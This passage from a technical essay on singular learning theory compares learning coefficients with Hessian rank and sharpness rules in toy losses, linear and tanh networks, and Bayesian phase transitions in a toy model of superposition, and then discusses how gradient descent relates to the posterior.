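Lau and colleagues designed an example in which the posterior has to choose between two sets of perfect solutions of different dimension. The excess loss is

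K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

K is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near the line, K is a positive multiple of (w₁ − 1)², so λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1, and K is approximately the eighth power of the distance from the origin, so the region where K is below ε is close to a disc of radius ε^(1/8). Its area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The posterior therefore puts more mass near the single point than near the entire line. Lau and colleagues use the population loss in place of the training loss. Under that simplification, the origin has roughly n^(1/4) times the mass of the line for large n, or about 10 times at n = 10,000 and about 100 times at n = 100 million. They plot the density at n = 5 and n = 100, before the two regions separate. On the w₁ axis between the origin and the line, K never exceeds 0.0067, so even at n = 100 the density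 there stays above half its maximum.

The example shows that the posterior does not always prefer the set of minima with the highest dimension. Counting dimensions works on the floor of a smooth valley, where each parameter that is not free along the valley lowers the log posterior mass by ½ log n. The same count here would lower it by ½ log n for the line and log n for the point, giving the line √n times as much mass as the point. The count fails because the loss rises so slowly around the origin.

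Lau and colleagues also use the example to support their objection that Hessian-based measures miss some forms of degeneracy, but here those measures correctly identify which minimum the posterior favours. The Hessian is zero at the origin, while on the line it has one positive eigenvalue, 2(1 + w₂²)⁴, which is at least 2. The rank, the trace and the largest eigenvalue therefore all favour the origin, as the posterior does. The rank gets only the odds wrong, because half the rank is 0 at the origin and 1/2 on the line, which would give odds of √n instead of n^(1/4).

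In fact, no two-parameter loss can make the rank rule pick a minimum with a higher λ. With two parameters, λ is at most 1/2 at rank 0, between 1/2 and 3/4 at rank 1, and exactly 1 at rank 2. These ranges touch but do not overlap. With three parameters they do overlap, and a small change to the example is enough:

K(w₁, w₂, w₃) = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)².

The minima are now the plane w₁ = 1 and the origin. On the plane, λ is still 1/2 and the Hessian still has one eigenvalue of at least 2. Near the origin, K is approximately the fourth power of the distance from it, and the low-loss region is a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. The posterior now favours the plane, with odds that grow as n^(1/4), while the rank and both versions of the sharpness rule favour the origin.

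### Whether sampling can separate such minima

For networks of practical size, researchers have to use the estimate λ̂ in place of λ, so it matters whether sampling can detect differences like these. When Lau and colleagues ran their estimator 500 times on their two-parameter example, with 1,000 training examples, the estimates clustered around the exact values of 1/2 and 1/4. But the Hessian rank orders the two minima the same way as λ does, so this result does not show that λ̂ captures anything beyond the rank.

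A better test is the experiment with losses proportional to w₁²w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁶, which both have a zero Hessian at the origin. The exact values of λ are 0.25 and 0.17. Over ten runs, the estimates averaged 0.14 and 0.11 with the sampling method that scales to large networks, and 0.19 and 0.12 with a more careful one. The averages are in the right order, but the standard deviation for the first loss was about 0.12 with the scalable method and 0.11 with the careful one. For both methods, this is larger than the gap between the two averages, so a single run could easily get the order wrong.

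Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found larger errors in their repeated-weight networks. The scalable method always underestimated λ. When the units square their values, the estimate was 10 per cent too low with one layer and 75 per cent too low with five. The method still ranked the networks correctly by depth, but not by activation function. With two layers, λ is 0.1875 if the units cube their values and 0.15 if they raise them to the fourth power, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093. The researchers used the same sampling settings throughout, and the estimator is known to be sensitive to them, so better tuning might remove some of the error.

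### A two-layer linear network

The rank rule also fails in a standard architecture, the linear network with one hidden layer. Multiply a two-dimensional input by a 2×2 matrix A and then by another 2×2 matrix B, and let the correct output always be zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have average square 1, the loss is

K = ‖BA‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of BA. The network has eight parameters and fits perfectly whenever BA = 0. This can happen in several ways.

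| Solution | Hessian rank r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, A invertible | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B both of rank one, BA = 0 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| B = 0, A of rank one | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| A = B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |

If A is invertible, the four entries of BA can replace the entries of B as coordinates. K is then a sum of four squares, so λ = 2. The minima here form a smooth valley, where λ is always half the rank of the Hessian.

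If both matrices have rank one, the range of A must be the null space of B. To first order, small changes dA and dB change the product by (dB)A + B(dA). Together, these two terms span only three of the four dimensions of 2×2 matrices, because neither can map the null space of A outside the range of B. The Hessian therefore has rank 3. The nearby solutions form a smooth five-dimensional set, so this is again a valley, and λ = 3/2.

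When B = 0 and A has rank one, two families of solutions cross. In suitable coordinates, A is diagonal with entries 1 and a, where a = 0 at the solution. If b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B, then K behaves like |b₁|² + a²|b₂|². The first term is a sum of two squares and contributes 1 to the learning coefficient. The second contributes 1/2, the smaller of the values for a (1/2) and b₂ (1). The learning coefficient is therefore 3/2, although the Hessian's rank has dropped to 2.

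At the origin, K has only fourth-order terms, so the Hessian is zero. The learning coefficient there is λ = 3/2, with m = 1. For a loss whose terms all have the same degree, λ at the origin is the smaller of the value given by scaling and the lowest λ at any other minimum. Scaling gives 8/4 = 2, because there are eight parameters and the loss has degree four. The lowest λ elsewhere is 3/2, at minima where both matrices have rank one. These minima lie on rays out of the origin along which K is zero, so every ball around the origin contains some of them, and the low-loss volume around them shrinks only as ε^(3/2).

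The origin's λ is therefore no lower than that of a pair of rank-one matrices, even though its Hessian is zero. The rank rule would favor the origin by a factor of n^(3/2), and the origin also has the lowest possible sharpness. Under the degeneracy rule, the last three solutions in the table tie, so the bounded terms in the free energy must separate them.

The value at the origin agrees with the formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, the statistical name for this kind of network. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), their result covers every combination of layer widths and target rank. For a zero target, if no layer is wider than the other two combined, λ is s²/8 − q/4, where s is the sum of the three widths and q is the sum of their squares. If s is odd, λ is larger by 1/8. When all three widths are 2, λ = 36/8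 − 12/4 = 3/2.

Aoyagi later extended the formula to any number of linear layers. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that the extended formula assumes the true function is linear and simple enough for the network to represent. Under this formula, adding a third 2×2 matrix leaves λ = 3/2 at the origin but raises m from 1 to 3.

The gap between rank and λ grows with width. For two d×d matrices and a zero target, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* quotes λ = 3d²/8 at the origin for even d, which is 3,750 for d = 100. Solutions in which A and B both have rank 50 form a smooth valley with a Hessian rank of 7,500, so they also have λ = 3,750. The actual difference in free energy between the origin and these solutions does not grow with n, but the rank rule would put the origin ahead by 3,750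 log n, or about 40,000 units at n = 50,000.

When d is odd, the origin is favoured over either valley by a factor of log n, because Aoyagi's formula gives m = 2 there. An odd d can't be split into two equal whole numbers, so there are two equally good ways to divide the rank between A and B, and the two corresponding families meet at the origin.

### Non-linear networks

Linear networks are a special case, and the Hessians in the table above differ. An exact match in a non-linear network would be more convincing, and the series expansion in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* leads to one. Take one input x, two hidden units and a target of zero. The output is a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x), where σ is the activation function. Expanding σ in powers gives

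c₁(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x + c₂(a₁b₁² + a₂b₂²)x² + c₃(a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³ + …

where the c's depend only on σ. Under mild conditions on the inputs, K behaves like the sum of the squares of those brackets whose coefficient c is not zero.

Suppose both incoming weights b₁ and b₂ are zero, and the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ are non-zero and differ in size. Write t for the first bracket, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and use it as a coordinate instead of b₁. Where t = 0, the two units cancel to first order, and the next bracket is a multiple of b₂² or b₂³. The leading behaviour of K then depends on σ:

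| Activation function | K behaves like | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | t² | 1/2 |
| tanh | t² + b₂⁶ | 2/3 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | t² + b₂⁴ | 3/4 |

These are the three losses from the start of the section, with two extra parameters that have no effect. Tanh has no second-order term, so its first correction is cubic.

The three rows belong to different networks, but learning selects among minima of a single network. The tanh network has another kind of perfect solution, with b₁ ≠ 0 and a₁ = a₂ = b₂ = 0. The two units cannot cancel there because tanh(b₁x) is not proportional to x, so K behaves like a₁² + (a₂b₂)². This gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m = 2.

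With squared error as the loss, both kinds of solution have exactly one non-zero Hessian eigenvalue. Where both incoming weights are zero, it is 2(a₁² + a₂²) times the average of x². At the other solution, it is twice the average of tanh²(b₁x). For any b₁, a₁ and a₂ can be chosen to make these values equal, so that all four eigenvalues match and no rule based on them can distinguish the two solutions. However, λ is 2/3 at the solution with zero incoming weights and 1 at the other. The posterior odds in favour of the solution with the smaller λ grow as n^(1/3)/log n, so they increase about fivefold from n = 1,000 to n = 1,000,000.

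Reducing b₁ slightly then makes the second solution flatter than the first. The sharpness rule now selects the second solution, while the posterior at large n still puts more probability near the first. The two solutions tie under the rank rule.

The Hessians are easy to match here because only one eigenvalue has to agree. At minima with thousands of non-zero eigenvalues, an exact match would require thousands of coincidences or a symmetry that forces the eigenvalues to agree. The rules can disagree without an exact match, but showing that they do requires knowing λ at both minima, and for larger non-linear networks we mostly have only upper bounds on λ.

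*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives the most general upper bound on the learning coefficient λ, for solutions in which all the hidden units that the target does not need have zero weights. To compute the bound, one counts independent terms in the expansion of the output, starting with those of lowest degree in the unneeded units' incoming weights. The total degree of the counted terms cannot exceed the number of these incoming weights, and the count cannot exceed the number of the same units' outgoing weights. A fraction of a term may be counted. Then 2λ is at most this count plus the rank that comes from the units the target does need.

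With two tanh units and a zero target, the size limit is 2, which fits one item of size 1 and a third of an item of size 3. That makes 4/3 items, so λ is at most half of that, 2/3, when all four weights are zero. For a single input, this bound equals the exact value Aoyagi found earlier. Once again, a zero Hessian does not lower λ, since the solution with only the incoming weights at zero also has λ = 2/3. With 100 tanh units, the limit of 100 exactly fits the ten items of sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, so λ is 5 in a network with 200 parameters.

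With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high. For the 2×2 linear network it gives 2 at the origin, where the exact value is 3/2. The proof requires a matrix of derivatives to have full rank, and points where the matrix loses rank could make λ lower. The paper leaves those points, and networks with more than one hidden layer, to future work.

Upper bounds alone also cannot show that two minima with the same Hessian differ in λ. Proving that λ is lower at one minimum requires a lower bound at the other that exceeds the first one's λ. The general lower bound, half the Hessian rank, cannot do this because it is the same at both minima and never exceeds λ at either.

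Aoyagi derives exact learning coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The method groups the inputs by which units are active, so that the network is linear within each group, and adds up the values from the linear formula. The paper does not compare these coefficients with Hessians. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) says that a broadly applicable way to calculate λ for singular models "remains elusive". The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues handles only two parameters at a time and requires a loss that behaves like a polynomial. They suggest freezing all but two weights of a larger network and computing λ for those two, which would at least give exact values for checking the sampling estimates.

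## Preferences that reverse as data grows

At finite n, curvature can outweigh a difference in λ. The posterior can therefore prefer the flatter of two minima with equal loss when data are scarce, and the more degenerate one as n grows. When the minima differ in loss, the preference usually shifts from the more degenerate minimum to the less degenerate one.

### A wide bowl and a narrow trough

Suppose a loss with two parameters has two equally good minima, A and B, far apart. Near A, the excess loss is ½ × 0.1 × (x² + y²), a shallow bowl. Near B, it is ½ × 4 × x², and y can take any value in an interval of length 1, so B is a trough with steep sides and a flat floor. The prior density is 1 near both.

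| | A (bowl) | B (trough) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.2 | 4 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.1 | 4 |
| Hessian rank | 2 | 1 |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 |

The sharpness rule favours A, while the rank rule and the degeneracy rule favour B. To see what the posterior favours, write h = 0.1 for the curvature of the bowl and H = 4 for the curvature of the trough. Both masses are Gaussian integrals. The mass around A is 2π/(nh) and the mass around B is √(2π/(nH)), so

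mass of A / mass of B = √(2πH/(nh²)).

A and B have equal mass at n = 2πH/h² ≈ 2,513. With 100 examples, A has about 5 times as much mass as B, and with 100,000 examples, B has about 6 times as much as A. The sharpness rule is therefore correct below 2,513 examples, and the degeneracy rule is correct above that. The order of their low-loss areas also reverses, at ε ≈ 1/2,000.

The number of examples at which B overtakes A grows as 1/h², so it can be far larger than any realistic dataset. If the bowl's curvature h were 0.001 instead of 0.1, B would overtake A only at about 25 million examples.

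A suitable function of the Hessian can reproduce this reversal. With τ = 2π, the Gaussian prior in Smith and Le's penalty also has density 1 per parameter at its centre. The penalty then favours A below about 2,390 examples and B above that, close to the exact answer. Such a reversal is therefore evidence that the number of free directions matters, but it can occur without the higher derivatives that distinguish λ from half the rank.

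With two parameters, the preference shifts gradually because the odds for the trough grow only as √n, but with more parameters the shift becomes abrupt. In 100 independent copies of the pair, the bowl has 200 gently curved directions, while the trough has 100 steep ones and 100 free ones. The crossover stays at 2,513 examples, but the odds for the bowl are now (2,513/n)^50. They are about 90,000 to 1 for the bowl at 2,000 examples and about 7,000 to 1 for the trough at 3,000.

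Singular learning theory describes such switches with terms from physics. A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. A Bayesian phase transition occurs when two phases swap places in the ranking by posterior probability, and the n at which they swap is the critical sample size. The two phases need not be the most probable ones, and both may have little posterior probability.

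### When the losses differ

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, approximate the free energy of each phase by

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L and λ belong to the best solution in the phase. The constant c collects everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the contribution of the prior. Now compare two phases, α and β, and let Δ stand for β's value minus α's. The free energies are equal when

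nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

If the constants are the same, this becomes

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL.

The left side is positive and increases with n once n is above 3. If β has the lower loss, ΔL is negative, and the equation has a solution only if Δλ is positive, meaning that β also has the higher λ. If β had both lower loss and lower λ, it would be preferred at every n.

For example, suppose β's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 1. The critical sample size is then about 650. If the loss gap is only 0.001, the critical sample size rises to about 9,100, because a smaller improvement in fit needs more data to outweigh the same extra complexity.

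The rule that reversals bring lower loss at higher λ assumes equal constant terms. It fails for the bowl and the trough, where the loss stays the same and λ falls from 1 to 1/2. That reversal happens because A starts with an advantage of 3.9 in the constant term. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) also warn that lower-order terms may affect the competition between solutions, and their transformers go through stages in which λ̂ falls.

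Chen and colleagues also derive a condition for two successive transitions, again assuming equal constants. For the posterior to pass from α to β and later from β to γ, the second transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the first. If it would reduce the loss by more, the posterior skips β and passes directly from α to γ.

The formula needs some caution when the two minima differ in loss, because at least one of them then fits imperfectly and may violate Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) say in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that, in their version of the theory, this condition needs checking at any degenerate minimum that is not global. Chen and colleagues also think it may be hard to tell from theory alone whether an asymptotic formula works at a given n, so they tested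 this by experiment.

### Six features in two dimensions

The test case comes from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues on superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The network takes six input features, compresses them to two numbers, and is trained to reconstruct all six. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases. Only one feature is active in each example, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

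Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular arrangements of these arrows are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon, so the network represents every feature, but the arrows are closer together and the features interfere more with one another.

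The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss curves upward in the other 17 directions. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the bias is negative enough to keep the sixth output at zero. These add three free parameters, leaving 14 curved directions. A variant of the 5-gon has a positive sixth bias of 1/12, the average value of the missing feature. Outputting this average lowers the loss a little, but it fixes the bias and forces the sixth arrow to have zero length, so those three parameters are no longer free.

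| Solution | Hessian rank | λ | Loss L | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5-gon with positive sixth bias | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The prior is a standard Gaussian, so it contributes half the squared length of the parameter vector to c, up to terms that cancel. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior counts against it.

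For the change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 2.75. Solving the equation with these values gives a critical sample size of 601.

To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. They drew ten datasets for each dataset size n and ran six chains on each dataset, for a total of 3,000 samples per dataset. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the polygon around the six arrows and by the number of positive biases. The dominant phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

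The 5-gon with a positive bias has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so it is strictly worse apart from the prior term. The formula predicts that the posterior will not concentrate on it. The sampler found it alongside the other two, but much less often.

With five input features instead of six, the formula predicts a change from a 4-gon to a 5-gon, and the samples show one. This test is looser because the loss is not analytic at the 4-gon, and Chen and colleagues list four values of λ for it, from 4 to 5.5. Depending on which value applies, their equation puts the transition between about 190 and 380 examples. With four features, the 4-gon fits perfectly, and it dominated at every n, as the theory predicts.

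The samples are reliable only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below 400 examples, the posterior spreads out so much that many samples do not resemble any known solution. At 4,000 examples, it is so concentrated that most chains stay in the phase where they began, so the proportions of samples in each phase mostly reflect the starting points.

### Other predictions for the same transition

We can learn little about degeneracy from the match between 601 and the sampled range until we know what other rules predict. Chen and colleagues don't report the following comparisons, which require only the numbers above.

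| Penalty in the free energy | Predicted n |
|---|---|
| λ log n, plus the prior term | 601 |
| (r/2) log n, plus the prior term | 601 |
| λ log n alone | 445 |
| ½ log n for each of the 18 parameters, plus the prior term | 134 |
| Sampled posterior | 600–700 |

Both polygons belong to the same network, so a penalty for the number of parameters is the same for each and cancels. Only the prior term would then oppose the 6-gon's better fit, and the 6-gon would be preferred from 134 examples on. In the samples, the 5-gon stays ahead for much longer than that. An account based on local free directions therefore matches the samples much better than one based on a fixed count of parameters.

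But the experiment cannot separate λ from the Hessian rank, because both polygons are minimally singular. Their λ is exactly half the rank, so the two rules give the same prediction at every n. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who worked on the experiment, explains the theory with the same kind of case. The minima in his example sit at different heights of the loss and use different numbers of squared terms, which is enough to produce a sequence of phase transitions. Testing whether degeneracy matters beyond rank would require two phases for which λ and rank predict different critical sample sizes, such as those with fourth-order directions in the previous section.

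The agreement is limited evidence because the calculation omits some constant terms. Chen and colleagues include only the prior's contribution and say that the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood. They omit other terms of bounded size, including the curvatures in the steep directions and the extent of the valley floor. Near n = 600, each unit of error in Δc moves the predicted transition by about 55 examples, so an omitted difference of two or three units would put the prediction outside the sampled range. The prior term alone accounts for the difference between 445 and 601.

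A single crossing also cannot show that the penalty grows as log n. At 650 examples, the 6-gon's better fit lowers its free energy by about 13.4 units, and any penalty of that size would put the transition there, whether or not the penalty grew with n. The evidence for the logarithm is that the value of λ follows from the geometry of the two polygons and was not fitted to the samples.

The paper is also inconsistent about the squared error. The likelihood it states for the network, and cites for the sampling, has half the squared error in the exponent, but the losses in the table are the full squared error. If the sampler used the stated likelihood, the relevant loss gap would be half as large. The prediction from λ and the prior would be about 1,320, and the prediction from a fixed parameter count about 270. The sampled transition would lie between them, and the experiment would no longer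 clearly favour either one. The close agreement at 601 holds if the sampler used the full squared error.

### The same network under gradient descent

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network by stochastic gradient descent. In one set of runs, they used 1,000 examples and started near a 4-gon, with a little random noise, so that training would pass through high-loss solutions early. Training moved from one known solution to another for fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds. In a second set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, when it is still widely spread.

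In both sets, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped quickly. The levels matched the losses of the critical points that Chen and colleagues had classified, so the solutions that dominate the posterior's phases are also the ones where training pauses. λ̂ rose whenever the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

The shared critical points are weaker evidence for a posterior-like preference than they might seem. Gradient descent slows wherever the gradient is small, and the posterior's phases lie around points where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues say the coincidence is to be expected, for separate reasons in Bayesian statistics and dynamical systems theory.

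The rise in λ̂ is more informative, but it also has problems. At the most degenerate solutions, the estimator returned negative values, which are impossible for λ. Tuning the sampler for individual solutions corrected this, but the training runs used fixed settings, so only the order of their estimates is meaningful. The starting points also matter, because λ̂ has much more room to rise than to fall in runs that begin near very degenerate, high-loss solutions.

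The training runs made eight kinds of move. Six were between versions of the 4-gon that differ in the signs and sizes of their biases. A large negative bias switches off an output, so the network no longer reconstructs that feature but gains free parameters. The other two moves were from a 4-gon with one positive bias to the 5-gon, and from the 5-gon to its variant with a positive bias. No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although that is the most distinctive transition of the posterior.

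The formula shows how far training departs from the posterior here. With 1,000 examples and the losses in the table, the 6-gon has about 1,700 times as much posterior mass as the 5-gon, which has about 30 times as much as its variant with a positive bias. The posterior samples at n = 1,000 put the three solutions in the same order. Among these solutions, gradient descent on 1,000 examples moved only to one with less posterior mass, never to one with more.

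Chen and colleagues suggest that such a gap can arise when two phases are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. A posterior assigns mass to a region whether or not an easy path leads to it. Gradient descent has to reach the region in small steps, so it can find a more accessible improvement and miss the larger one. They acknowledge that the move to the 6-gon may happen with a low probability at each step.

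### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these observations, Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior also transitions between the same two phases at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, and the posterior transition the antecedent of the training transition.

The hypothesis allows the posterior to have transitions that never appear in training, so the missing move to the 6-gon does not refute it. It also allows the critical sample size to differ from the amount of data used in training. For example, the equation gives a critical sample size of about 1,600 for the move from the 5-gon to its variant with a positive bias, so this move has an antecedent even though it occurred in training with only 1,000 examples.

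The hypothesis requires so little that it is fairly easy to satisfy. A move in training normally lowers the loss. If it also raises λ and the constants are not too different, the equation has a solution at some n. The test therefore mostly checks whether λ rises when the loss falls. At minimally singular solutions, a rise in Hessian rank would satisfy it just as well. The clearest counterexample would be a move that lowers both the loss and λ, without a larger constant term to offset those decreases.

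Chen and colleagues plotted the free energy curves for all eight kinds of move, estimating λ where they had no exact value. Six kinds appear to have antecedents. Chen and colleagues call the other two, both between very degenerate 4-gons, inconclusive because the curves cross at such a small n that slight changes to λ̂ or the constants could remove the crossing.

Elliott and colleagues tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the network earns. Under their assumptions, the free energy formula and the equation for the critical sample size keep the same form. They then trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere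 else.

In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it took a fixed route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The environment has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. Regret fell sharply between these stages, and λ̂ rose sharply at the same points. The hypothesis predicts changes in this direction, and this network is much larger than the toy model. But the researchers did not sample the posterior to check whether it makes the same transitions.

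They also found that λ̂ drifted downward during the final stage in every run, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. When regret is constant, the posterior should favour lower λ as n grows, so the drift is consistent with the equal-loss case. The training algorithm could equally have caused the drift, since it may favour some parameters over others that produce the same behaviour.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of transformers that first learn a simple general method and later replace it with a more complex and accurate one.

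A more demanding version of the hypothesis would predict when a transition happens. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with the rates of chemical reactions. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the slope was positive with one method of detecting transitions and negative with a cruder one, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. In networks that learn modular addition, the slope had the expected sign, but the fit explained little of the variation.

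That test may have measured the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada lists finding a method to estimate such barriers as an open problem. Training does not reach the 6-gon even though its free energy is much lower, which also suggests that the test measured the wrong quantity.

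Here too, it remains unproven that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior. Murfet told Filan that it seemed to in the toy model, but that it is very unclear whether this holds in general. One difficulty is that n means different things in the two settings. For the posterior, it is the number of independent examples, while training may use the same 1,000 examples thousands of times. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes a link by modelling long training runs as diffusion through a porous space whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient.

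### Sudden changes caused by curvature

A network's solution can also change suddenly without any competition between volumes. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied linear networks with weight decay, a penalty of strength γ on the squared size of the weights. They examined how the best solution changes with γ instead of n.

The smallest case with one hidden layer has two weights, u and w, and predicts y by u·w·x. Let the averages of x², xy and y² all be 1. The loss with weight decay is

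(uw − 1)² + γ(u² + w²).

At the origin, where the network outputs zero for every input, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2γ + 2 and 2γ − 2. If γ is above 1, both are positive and the origin is the best solution, because the penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the data. When γ falls below 1, the second eigenvalue becomes negative, the origin becomes a saddle, and the best solutions move to u = w = ±√(1 − γ).

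The weights change continuously, but their rate of change is infinite at γ = 1. The second derivative of the minimum loss with respect to γ jumps there, which physicists call a second-order phase transition. Ziyin and Ueda prove that one-hidden-layer linear networks have such a transition when γ equals the magnitude of the average of xy, which measures how strongly the input predicts the output.

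Differences in degeneracy don't cause this reversal, because the best solutions on each side of the transition are isolated, bowl-shaped minima with λ = 1. λ drops to 3/4 only at γ = 1, where the loss is fourth order in one direction. Ziyin and Ueda also take a limit in which the free energy of the whole network is its minimum loss, so the volume around a solution doesn't affect the comparison.

With more hidden layers, the change is a jump. The smallest case with two hidden layers has three weights, which all have the same size b at the best solution. The loss is then (b³ − 1)² + 3γb². Its only second-order term is 3γb², so the origin is a local minimum for every positive γ. When γ falls below about 0.40, another minimum has a lower loss, and the best value of b jumps from 0 to about 0.79. Ziyin and Ueda call this a first-order transition. As in the toy model of superposition, the preferred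 solution switches between two minima, but here the preference depends only on their losses, including the penalty. Linear regression, which has no hidden layer, has no transition of either kind. Ziyin and Ueda also report the same transitions in non-linear networks of the corresponding depths.

Training can look abrupt for related reasons. When Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with hidden layers from the origin, using noisy gradient descent, the loss stayed on a long plateau before it fell. With more than one hidden layer, it rose slightly first, as the weights climbed out of the local minimum at zero. Research on deep linear networks has long described similar plateaus near saddle points. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore evidence for degeneracy only if λ also changes by an amount that the Hessian does not account for.

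A change in the preferred solution as n grows does not show whether degeneracy or curvature caused it. A Gaussian prior acts like weight decay whose strength per example falls as 1/n. Suppose x predicts y only weakly, so that the average of xy is 0.01, and each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. In the two-weight network, the prior then corresponds to γ = 1/(2n), which falls to 0.01 at n = 50. Until then, the posterior density is highest at the origin. As n grows past 50, an eigenvalue of the Hessian at the origin changes sign, and the peak splits into two that move away from the origin.

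## What gradient descent prefers among equally degenerate solutions

In the toy model of superposition, gradient descent and the posterior favored different solutions, but those solutions differed in both loss and λ. Comparing minima with equal loss and equal λ is a cleaner test, because the degeneracy rule then favors none of them and any preference must come from something else.

The two-weight network a·b·x with loss (ab − 1)² has minima that are equally degenerate but differ in curvature. At every minimum where both weights are positive, λ = 1/2 and m = 1, but the non-zero curvature 2(a² + b²) rises from 4 at (1, 1) to about 200 at (10, 0.1).

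### The posterior along the curve

With a flat prior, the posterior perpendicular to the curve is a Gaussian whose width is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), so it is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). If u = log(a/b) measures position along the curve, a small change du corresponds to a length of ½√(a² + b²) du, which is about seven times longer at (10, 0.1). The square roots cancel when width is multiplied by length, so equal intervals of u have equal posterior mass.

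The cancellation is exact at every n. In the coordinates p = ab and u, the area element da db equals ½ dp du, and the loss (p − 1)² does not depend on u. The posterior therefore gives ratios a/b between 1 and 10 the same mass as ratios between 10 and 100. The prior must be cut off somewhere, or the total mass would be infinite. A disc of fixed small radius holds about seven times as much mass around (1, 1) as around (10, 0.1), so the comparison depends on how one groups the solutions. Grouping by a/b is natural here because multiplying a and dividing b by the same number changes neither the function nor areas in parameter space.

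A Gaussian prior with density proportional to exp(−τ(a² + b²)/2) breaks the tie. With τ = 1, it favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1) by a factor of e⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10²¹. With τ = 0.01, the factor is only 1.6. Neither factor changes with n. This prior favours shorter weight vectors, and these have lower curvature only because the curvature on this curve is proportional to a² + b². If the prior is ten times wider for a than for b, the favoured point moves to about (3.16, 0.32), where the curvature is about 20, compared with 4 at (1, 1).

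### What the step size rules out

Gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by −η times the gradient. Close to a minimum with curvature h, a displacement z in the curved direction produces a gradient of hz, so one step turns z into (1 − ηh)z. The displacement shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) traces this condition to earlier work by Wu, Ma and E, and notes that it applies in "regular" cases.

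On the curve, the condition becomes a² + b² < 1/η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where a is between about 0.32 and 3.15, so it cannot settle at (10, 0.1) unless it lands there exactly. Near that point, each step multiplies a small displacement from the curve by about −19. In a run started at (10, 0.101), the error ab − 1 goes from 0.01 to −0.19, 3.6, −66 and about −9,800 as the run diverges. With η above 0.5, no point on the curve is stable.

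Curvature thus gives a prediction we can test by running the algorithm, whereas λ is 1/2 on both sides of the limit and so cannot distinguish them. The condition involves the largest eigenvalue, so it supports the sharpness rule based on that eigenvalue, not the determinant or rank rule. It only sets an upper limit, so it does not by itself favor (1, 1) over (3, 1/3).

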